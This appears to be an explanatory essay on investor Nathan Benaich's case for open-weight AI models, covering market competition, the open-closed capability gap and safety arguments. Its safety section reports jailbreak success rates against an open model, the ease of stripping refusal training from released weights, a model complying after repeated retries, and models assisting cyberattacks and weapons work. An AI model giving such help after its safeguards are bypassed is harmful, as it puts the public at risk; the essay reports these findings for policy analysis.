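# Nathan Benaich's views on open-source AI models and open weights

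## Who Nathan Benaich is and why he defends open models

Nathan Benaich is the founder of Air Street Capital, a venture firm that invests in AI companies. He writes the State of AI Report, a free annual slide deck on AI research, industry, politics and safety. In the disputes of 2023 and 2024 over how to regulate AI, he sided with developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

After a degree at Williams College, Benaich earned a doctorate at Cambridge in computational and experimental cancer research, studying how to stop cancer from spreading. He began investing in 2013 and founded Air Street in 2019. Its third fund, of $232 million, made it the largest venture firm in Europe with a single general partner. He announced the fund on Air Street Press, where he and the firm publish essays and newsletters. He co-wrote the State of AI Report with Ian Hogarth from its first edition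 in 2018 until 2022, and has been its sole author since 2023.

### What counts as open

A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps this file private and sells access to the model, often through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Strictly speaking, a model is open source only if the developer also releases the code and the information about training data that another team would need to study and rebuild it.

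Many well-known "open" models fail the stricter test. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, classes Meta, Mistral and Alibaba as "mostly closed" and only a few groups, such as the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), as mostly open. Benaich often uses "open source" for both kinds of model, as many people do. This matters for his argument because evidence about free code does not always apply to free weights.

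### The quarrel he joined

Benaich made his case at length in "The case for open source AI", an essay he and Alex Chalmers published on Air Street Press in February 2024. They were responding to a change in attitude toward open source at the leading AI companies and to EU policymaking that, in their view, had come close to harming it.

The change of mood was clearest at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 with a 98-page report that withheld the model's architecture, hardware and training data. Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* that critics mocked the company's name. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the secrecy to The Verge. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he said of the company's earlier openness, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing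 AI was unwise.

Benaich and Chalmers quote those words as the clearest sign that the big labs had turned against openness. But they cut the middle of the passage, where Sutskever makes his claim conditional on AI at some point becoming extraordinarily powerful. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interview clip from that April, he called open release "a great thing" at lower levels of capability, mainly because it keeps power from collecting in the hands of a few companies. He also admitted in both interviews that competition explained OpenAI's secrecy at that time better than safety did, which supports what Benaich suspected. The two men disagree less than the shortened quotation suggests. Both worry about concentrated power, but they differ on whether that worry should give way at some level of capability.

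The near miss in Brussels concerned the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. GitHub, Hugging Face (the main website for sharing open models), the research group EleutherAI and three other organisations responded in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, asking for proportionate duties and separate treatment of open development. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), talks stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules on foundation models. By 7 December a compromise that exempted open models had leaked, according to *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023),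 and the deal that followed also contained an exemption.

Paul Keller explained the EU AI Act's terms in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). Developers of general-purpose models must document them and comply with copyright law. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law treats the model as a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. Developers of open models below that threshold are exempt from most of the documentation duties, but they must still comply with copyright law and provide a summary of their training content. Above the threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. Creative Commons (2023) considered the result promising for open source compared with the Parliament's text. Keller welcomed the tiers but disliked the exemption, because a developer who merely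 wanted to avoid paperwork could adopt an open licence and end up less transparent than its closed rivals.

Benaich and Chalmers call this an "existential challenge" that last-minute lobbying narrowly averted. That seems too strong for duties that the open developers had asked to adjust, not abolish. The lobbying also fits badly with their claim that regulation would favour entrenched interests. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group critical of corporate lobbying, describes the German start-up Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies as both lobbying against binding rules on foundation models, so on that account the incumbents wanted what Benaich wanted. But downes.ca, in its notice of *The case for open source AI* (2024), agreed with him that much of the push for AI ethics aimed at regulatory capture, meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves.

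### The argument of the 2024 essay

Part of the essay concerns safety, where Benaich and Chalmers put the burden of proof on those who would restrict open models. The rest is about progress and markets. It begins by imagining a 2024 in which AT&T and AOL control access to the web, pages load slowly, venture funding is scarce, and Amazon is still a bookshop. They argue that the real internet avoided this through choices that could have gone the other way. Telecoms companies lobbied in the 1990s for proprietary alternatives to open standards. Microsoft tried to control the web with expensive server software, but lost to a free bundle called LAMP (the Linux operating system, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and a few programming languages). Benaich and Chalmers argue that AI will be infrastructure too, so a handful of gatekeepers would slow it down in the same way.

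This is a reasonable account of the past, but as a forecast it leaves out who will spend the money to train a leading AI model and then give it away. Many contributors can improve free server software a piece at a time, and a copy costs almost nothing. A leading AI model is ready only at the end of a training run that one organisation has to pay for. Atkinson cites an estimate of $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0.

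The essay's research examples also give limited support for releasing weights today. Benaich and Chalmers list the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), an early method of making realistic images. The paper described the method in enough detail for other researchers to copy and vary it. They also list TensorFlow and PyTorch, free toolkits that spare researchers from writing low-level software, and Hugging Face's Transformers library, which made ready-trained models easy to use. Their other examples are BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 with its code and weights, and OpenAI's GPT-2 and CLIP. All of these advanced the field, but GANs spread as a published idea, and the toolkits are code, which Google and Meta could share without giving away a product. Only BERT and the OpenAI models are precedents for releasing weights, and they date from a time when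 selling access to such models was hardly a business.

To show the value of openness, Benaich and Chalmers cite a Harvard Business School analysis which found that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. That estimate covers software but not trained weights, so it should be applied to open models with caution. They also say robotics languished for years partly because researchers faced proprietary interfaces and had few open libraries.

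Benaich and Chalmers' argument is stronger for start-ups that build their products on someone else's closed model. The provider can change its terms of service without asking. It also updates the model constantly, and Benaich and Chalmers know of start-ups whose products broke at random after such updates. When demand surges, responses slow down or stop, and if they stop, a company with no other supplier can't operate. If only a few large companies had powerful models, they could also charge what they liked, because hardly any start-up could afford to train its own. Benaich and Chalmers predict that these companies would say they were keeping their models closed for safety when their real reason was profit. This is an argument for open weights, because a start-up that has downloaded a model can keep that exact version running for as long as it likes, on hardware of its choosing.

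Their last example, Databricks, is meant to show that openness can be profitable. The creators of Apache Spark, an open framework for processing data, founded the company. They used the free software to win adoption and sold proprietary features on top of it to large customers. They kept contributing to Spark as the business grew.

Benaich has money in companies that follow this pattern and in companies that do not. Air Street backs Black Forest Labs, whose FLUX image models had passed 400 million downloads by December 2025, according to Air Street Press' *Black Forest Labs raises $300M to power frontier visual intelligence*. Those open releases bring in paying customers and, as Fortune (2026) put it, "are not charity". Air Street also backs Poolside, which publishes its Laguna coding models under permissive licences. Any start-up in the portfolio that builds on other people's models gains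 when good ones are free. But Air Street Capital also lists ElevenLabs and Synthesia, which sell proprietary voice and video generation. Benaich therefore has a financial interest in open models, but also in proprietary ones, and Air Street announced the Black Forest Labs investment nearly two years after the essay.

### Do open models loosen the hold of large companies?

Atkinson, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, disputes the idea that open developers deserve legal exemptions because they disrupt oligopolies. He was in-house counsel at Ai2, an open developer, until January 2025. He argues that a company needs capital, computing power, exclusive data, scarce researchers and a way to reach customers to build and sell a leading model. The same few companies hold most of these, and publishing weights redistributes none of them. Most small businesses don't want the weights either,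 since paying for an API is usually cheaper and easier than running a model. Atkinson also doubts the underdog story behind the LAMP example. Open source has tended to upset markets when one giant used it against another, as IBM did with its billion-dollar investment in Linux and Google did with Android. Android is a very successful open-source system, but it shares a duopoly with Apple's iOS, and the two now run about 99.5% of the world's phones.

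His comparison of company valuations is less persuasive. Between the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT, and 30 November 2025, Microsoft rose from $1.7 trillion to $3.66 trillion and Google from $1.2 trillion to $3.86 trillion, while the French open-weight developer Mistral reached $14 billion. But those valuations reflect everything Microsoft and Google sell. Benaich's claim also depends on how the market would look if nobody had released open models, which the comparison cannot show.

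Two other papers support Atkinson's scepticism. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that weights are useless without the computing power, tools and engineers to run them, so releasing them does not create a public good in the way that free software did. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) says that open tools lower barriers for newcomers, but warns that dominant firms can use openness to entrench themselves while profiting from the community's unpaid work.

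Later events have mostly supported Atkinson's view of market structure. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) describes the frontier, meaning the most capable models available, as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose best models are all closed. He puts the 2026 capital spending of four American cloud companies at roughly $733 billion. In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers share more than three million models, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require NVIDIA's hardware. He may well keep the promise, but the largest supplier of AI chips would still own the site.

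The best reply on Benaich's behalf is that open models can help customers without displacing anyone. He makes this argument himself in *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1*, a July 2026 Air Street Press essay about an open-weight coding model that can run, in compressed form, on one desktop-class machine. He writes that such a model need not be the best in the world, "only capable enough that ownership becomes a credible alternative to dependence". Customers who could leave a supplier have some bargaining power even if they stay.

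Standard economics suggests why this could matter in a concentrated market. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a benchmark with m identical firms, whose market power is set at 1/m. Going from one firm to three cuts market power from 1 to 0.33, while going from ten to twenty-five cuts it only from 0.10 to 0.04, so the first few alternatives reduce it the most. An open-weight model counts as an alternative only if it is good enough for the job, the customer can afford to run it, and the licence allows the use. Benaich notes that licences vary. The one for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, requires a separate agreement once a business that sells access to the model passes $20 million in revenue.

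Prices are the most direct check on the 2024 essay's warning that a few companies would set their own. The 2026 report cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. So for a given level of ability, buyers have not faced the price-setting that Benaich and Chalmers feared. Open models probably helped lower the cost, but so did better engineering and competition among the closed labs, and the figure doesn't separate their effects. Cheaper AI has not drawn customers away from the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined annualised revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer.

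## How the State of AI Report has tracked the gap between open and closed models

Benaich's claim that customers can turn to open models depends partly on how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. He has reported on that gap in every edition of the State of AI Report since 2022, and his finding has changed almost every year.

### The findings from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Benaich and Hogarth reported that independent labs were rapidly open-sourcing work that the major labs had kept closed. By the 2023 edition, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and human exams, and other developers were trying to match it with smaller models and better training data.

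Open models were well behind closed ones in mid-2023. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, the first GPT-4 scores 126, and Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023, scores 113. By Epoch AI's count, about 14 months passed before DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model from China, caught up with GPT-4.

The 2024 edition, published on 10 October, had a very different finding. Benaich (2024) wrote in *State of AI Report 2024*, "Open models closed the gap," pointing to Meta's success in competing near the proprietary frontier. Epoch's scores support him for that summer. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July, scored 128, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130, a difference too small to separate them. But four weeks before the report appeared, OpenAI released its first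 o1 models, which reason at length before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, scored almost 137, which widened the closed models' lead from two points to nearly nine.

Benaich acknowledged this in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), writing that the leading labs had converged for a while but that "it was not to last". Not every test had shown a tie. In *The State of AI report 2024 is available*, ndurner (2024) pointed out that Llama 3.1-405B did significantly worse on MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of machine-learning engineering. "Closed the gap" was a fair description in August 2024 but was out of date by October.

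A year later, in *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) gave OpenAI a narrow lead and described three Chinese families of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, as credible alternatives on reasoning and coding. In Air Street Press (2025) he put them "within a few points". Qwen was that close on Epoch's general index, where its best model from that July scored about four points below GPT-5. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K2 were eight or nine points behind, about as far as open models had been after o1-mini.

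Benaich also reported that 40% of new fine-tunes on Hugging Face, which are models that someone has trained further for their own purpose, were built on Qwen. The figure is good evidence that Chinese models had replaced Llama as developers' usual starting point, but it doesn't measure capability at the frontier, because developers also choose a base model for its size, licence and how easily they can adapt it.

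The comparison most favourable to open models appeared in Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), the April newsletter. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 45.3 on a coding benchmark for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That was 94.6% of the score of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship, at roughly one-fifteenth of the price, which is attractive for a company with a lot of routine code to write. But the comparison makes the gap look much smaller than it is. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.1 level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and about five points below Opus 4.6. The difference in benchmark scores may also come from the hardest and most valuable tasks, which a percentage doesn't show.

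When the latest edition came out on 8 October 2026, closed labs held all the leading positions. Benaich reported that Anthropic led the Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult tests, and that Google led Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. In two years, his account had changed from open models closing the gap to no open developer competing for the lead. Open models had improved enormously in that time, but so had closed ones.

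### The prediction about OpenAI's o1

Each edition ends with predictions for the following year. In October 2024 Benaich predicted that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this as a hit, on the grounds that DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 on three benchmarks. DeepSeek reported those scores in its own paper, which State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* quotes.

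| Benchmark | Content | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 competition mathematics problems | 79.8% | 79.2% | 0.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software repairs | 49.2% | 48.9% | 0.3 points |

These small margins amount to less than a fifth of one problem on AIME, four or five problems on MATH-500, and one or two repairs on SWE-bench Verified. Minor changes in testing conditions can easily produce differences of this size. Benaich's 2026 edition cites a controlled study in which researchers changed only the tools, context and feedback around GLM-5.1. The model's success rate on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%.

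The three benchmarks are also the ones R1 won, and the State of AI Report acknowledges that o1 "retained an edge elsewhere". On Epoch's broader index, o1 scored 140.6 at its high setting, slightly above the 139.6 scored by the improved R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025. On this evidence, DeepSeek matched o1 but did not clearly surpass it.

There is still a good case for the grade. When Benaich made the prediction, OpenAI had released only o1-mini and a preview of o1, which scored about 135 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek compared R1 with the full o1, a considerably stronger model released in December. R1 also came out on 20 January 2025, only a little over three months after the prediction. In State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, Benaich ranks this as his best call by difficulty and concludes that reasoning advantages "diffused faster than the closed-model story implied". That conclusion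 is right, and would be even if R1 had lost each comparison by half a point.

It is therefore fair to call the prediction a hit, but only just. It set no minimum margin or number of benchmarks, so three narrow wins were enough to satisfy it. "Open source" is accurate only in Benaich's looser sense, because DeepSeek published R1's weights without the training data. R1 had also caught up only with o1 and not with OpenAI, which had announced o1's successor, o3, a month earlier.

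A later grade is harder to defend. In 2025 Benaich predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. He explained afterwards, in the essay that quotes the R1 scores, that the result should cover broad capability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The 2026 edition still recorded a hit because Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place in July on Arena's web development board, which covers one kind of task. State of AI Report (2026) defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, which fits this case better. Benaich openly says that he and his team grade their own predictions, and they publish a reason for every verdict so readers can check them. They count 33 of 69 graded predictions as hits.

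### Two ways to measure the gap

R1 shows why a single figure for the gap can mislead. It matched a closed model that was weeks old, but OpenAI already had a better one. Researchers can compare the scores of the best open and best closed models on the same day, which gives a gap in points. Or they can count back from the best open model's release to when a closed model first scored at least as high, which gives a lag in months.

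yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this calculation with the Intelligence Index in June 2026. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, with a score of 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. But the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, stood at 60, so the gap was nine points.

The 3.4-month lag describes progress that open developers have already made. It does not predict when an open model will gain the next nine points and reach 60, which no one can know in advance. The two measures can also change independently. If Anthropic had released a model the next day that scored 65, the gap would have grown to 14 points, but GLM-5.2's lag would still have been 3.4 months.

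The measure that matters depends on the customer. A firm with a fixed task, such as sorting invoices, can use an open model as soon as one is good enough, so the lag is how long it has to wait. A firm whose competitors use the best closed model has to worry about the nine-point gap. Benaich's argument for ownership as an alternative to dependence is much stronger for the first kind of firm.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and by an average of seven points. For January to May 2026 it found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points. The later figures are slightly worse for open models, but they are weak evidence of a widening gap because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the two calculations used different methods.

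The definition of catching up affects the result more than the date does. Because its scores have margins of error, Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials, so an open model could be somewhat worse and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

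### Why the estimates disagree

Four months is near the low end of the available estimates. Researchers who compared 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't normally see. For each benchmark they set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each one. This gave them about 110 measurements.

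The most likely explanation is that public scores overstate the ability of open models. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test improves, without making it much better at anything else. Closed labs can do both, but smaller developers that need good benchmark results to attract attention have more reason to. Epoch cites this pattern as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

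Other causes could account for some of the difference. The private tests contain a different mix of tasks, including all of the comparison's reasoning benchmarks, where open models trailed most. To keep the questions secret, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models. A badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which may have helped closed models. These problems make the figure of 8 to 10 months less certain, but they don't make the public figure more trustworthy. A customer's own work is more like a private test than a public one, because the developer has never seen it.

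These estimates also all leave out closed models that the public cannot use or that have too few published results. In the April newsletter, for example, Benaich reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release, scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 53.4% for Opus 4.6. So when he compared GLM-5.1 with Opus 4.6 in the same issue, Anthropic had already surpassed Opus 4.6 by a wide margin. Leaving out Mythos Preview is reasonable in a comparison for customers choosing between products, but it is a serious omission in a claim about how close open developers are to the frontier.

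The sources also disagree about the trend. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. yaroslavvb found that it peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, and then shrank to between two and three and a half months. The choice of starting point explains part of the disagreement, because V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart and R1 was a far better reasoner. yaroslavvb also measures the lag only on days when a new best open model appears, which is when open models compare best with closed ones, while Epoch averages over every day, including the weeks when closed labs are extending their lead. In computer security, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a lag of four to seven months. Overall, the evidence supports a lag of at least four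 months, and probably more on unfamiliar work, but it does not settle whether the lag is growing.

The gap between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index changed quickly during 2026. In April, the firm's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens as gap to frontier* later put the gap at four points, with Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Opus 5 at 61. By November, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with different tests. Its Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 46. That score is not comparable with the earlier ones, so it doesn't show that open models got worse.

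The same list shows how much the open frontier now depends on one company. Tencent's Hy4, in second place, scored 35, eleven points behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi has 2.8 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Hy4, so running it takes far more hardware. For customers who can't afford that hardware, the best open model they can run is much further from the frontier than the headline gap suggests.

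## His arguments against restricting open weights on safety grounds

In their February 2024 essay, Benaich and Chalmers responded to critics who feared that open models would help people run scams, make deepfakes, interfere in elections or produce biological and chemical weapons. Some of these critics thought models were already that dangerous, and others expected them to become so within a few years. Benaich and Chalmers mostly answered the first group, but most of the evidence since then concerns the second group's fear.

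### Who has to prove what

Benaich and Chalmers argued that the burden of proof lay with anyone who wanted to "fundamentally change how we develop and use technology". Publishing models was still common in early 2024, so they thought those who wanted to restrict it had to justify the change. They also complained that well-funded safety organisations had lobbied for rules that would ban existing open models, and that some safety research had turned into activism.

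The principle is reasonable for a ban on models that people already use. It is weaker for a new model with abilities that no open model has had before, because publishing it is also a change, and the developer knows more than anyone else about what it can do. A government that holds back a harmless model loses its benefits for a while but can allow its release later, whereas a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it. This doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous, but it is a good reason to ask for some evidence before release.

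Both sides can use the test of marginal risk, which is the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and books. The result depends heavily on the comparison. A good model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine. Compared with an equally capable closed model, it adds risk mainly through people whom the closed model's developer would have refused, detected or banned. Almost any release adds little risk compared with the previous open model, so a developer who always chose that comparison could pass the test every time while the total risk grew very large.

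### Biological weapons

Benaich and Chalmers' main claim about marginal risk is that a language model compresses public knowledge, which people could easily find with a search engine. They add that books already contain instructions for biological weapons but don't give readers a laboratory. They cite a study by RAND, an American research organisation, as evidence.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 15 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. The four scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and one of two unnamed language models. Three extra teams, all with a model, had different mixes of experience. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member.

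Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3 instead of the 5 an ordinary average would give. The geometric mean makes sense here because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails.

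They found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. According to AI CERTs, a training company that summarised the results, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

Benaich and Chalmers reported this as showing that language models "were no better" than search engines, which is too strong because a study with so few teams can easily miss a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the people on each team probably mattered much more than access to a model, and they wanted future studies to use more researchers and more models. They tested models from summer 2023 and did not measure how far those models were from being useful to an attacker. Walsh (2024) warned policymakers at the time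 not to treat the result as conclusive.

Later studies separate the two parts of Benaich and Chalmers' claim. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets using only the internet, and the novices with models beat them on three. These results contradict the claim about search engines quite directly, because both comparison groups could use them.

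The claim about laboratories is better supported. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with leading closed models. Over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them.

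The models seemed to help a little. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They estimate from pooled data that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be slightly negative or more than a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

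Hong and colleagues tested closed models, but without the safety filters that normally screen requests, which is how people can run a downloaded model. Open models have since reached about the general level of the closed models of mid-2025. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much an open model of early 2026 would help a novice in a laboratory, which is probably a modest amount. It is a much poorer guide to how much later models would help, or how much trained biologists would benefit.

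### Misinformation and jailbreaks

On misinformation, Benaich and Chalmers relied on a paper in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that placed the fear of AI-generated falsehoods in "an old and broad family of moral panics" and found little real-world evidence for concern. The comparison has some force, because getting people to read and believe a false story was always harder than writing one. But earlier panics don't show whether this fear is justified, and ChatGPT was little more than a year old when the essay appeared. The paper also covers only part of what the critics feared, since a fraudster with a deepfake may have to fool only one person.

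Benaich and Chalmers pointed out that closed models are not secure either. Users kept finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and providers were playing "whack-a-mole" with them. Large companies can also be slow to fix ordinary software. In 2018 a researcher told Facebook about a flaw in an outside app that exposed data on 120 million users, and Facebook said its investigation might take six months. Apple once took more than 180 days to disclose a reported flaw.

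These examples show that a company's control over its product does not guarantee good behaviour. But a company that is slow to act can still fix a closed model for everyone, while the developer of an open model cannot update the copies people have downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its case for caution mainly on this difference.

A closed model's developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, ban users and, if necessary, withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why most of these protections disappear once the weights are public. Filters, monitoring and bans work only while requests pass through a system the developer controls. Refusal training is part of the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. They can also copy the model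 to private machines, where nobody can monitor its use. AISI concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Tests of recent open models support this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined an open-weight model from Z.ai, as Zhipu is known outside China. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers reached similar conclusions about other open models. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task and then complied after a few more attempts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked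 fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. It also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, so open developers can still make their safeguards better or worse.

People misuse closed models too. In his 2026 report, Benaich describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop this work, as Benaich and Chalmers would have predicted. But Anthropic runs the service, so it was able to discover and report the activity. Z.ai could not have done this if the group had run a Z.ai model on private hardware.

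### Inspecting code and inspecting weights

Benaich and Chalmers expected openness to make AI safer because "the best researchers can scrutinize every line of code". This is a familiar argument for open-source software, where a programmer can read the code, find the faulty line and send in a correction. But nobody can find out why a model gives dangerous advice by reading its billions of weights. Even a researcher who finds a harmful tendency by testing usually has to train the model further to change it, and the correction reaches only people who download the new version.

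Their other argument, that openness has driven safety research, carries over much better. They cite Beren Millidge, a former researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, who credited people outside the largest labs with contributions to sparse coding, a method of separating the concepts inside a model. Millidge also thought amateur experiments with Meta's Llama models had improved methods for training models on human preferences. Researchers need the weights for much of this work because they have to measure or change what happens inside the model. AISI agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights.

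That is a strong reason to keep good open models available to researchers, but it does not show that every leading model should be public. Researchers can learn a lot from models somewhat behind the frontier, and a developer can give selected teams access to the weights of a newer one. But the developer then decides who may examine its work, and a critic in a small university group is probably less likely to get access than a friendly institute.

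### Enforcement and staged release

Benaich and Chalmers end by warning that a clampdown would require the kind of internet policing that the most authoritarian countries practise. This is a good argument against banning models that are already public, since a government would have to search for copies on private machines. It is less convincing for new models, because a rule could apply to the developer before release. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, as they say in their argument about competition, so a regulator would have few companies to supervise.

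Models from foreign developers are harder to restrict. If a Chinese company publishes one, another government would have to block websites and pursue copies to keep its citizens from using it, which is close to what Benaich and Chalmers feared. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, so their prediction remains untested there.

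A government or developer can also choose a staged, or tiered, release, which falls between a ban and immediate publication. The developer first gives the model to safety testers and selected users, then offers it as a monitored service, and publishes the weights only if the marginal risk looks acceptable. More capable models would need more evidence at each stage, while weak ones could be published immediately. This keeps most of the benefits Benaich cares about, though people who need the weights have to wait for them.

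Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The high bypass rates that Fasano and colleagues measured in September suggest that the delay achieved little. The decision to delay was also Z.ai's own. Even in the United States, the White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

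### Cyber security

A person who gets biological instructions from a model still has to do the laboratory work, but in computer security the model can do much of the work itself, so the need for practical work offers little protection. Benaich and Chalmers wrote in 2024 that better open models "do nothing" to spread dangerous information or act on it. That fairly described most chatbots at the time, but current models can work as agents, using software tools over many steps and correcting their own mistakes.

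AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones at this work. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier, and each attempt cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

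In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch used different tests, so its higher figure does not mean the gap had widened again. Either way, defenders have about half a year to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic tried to use that time in April by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

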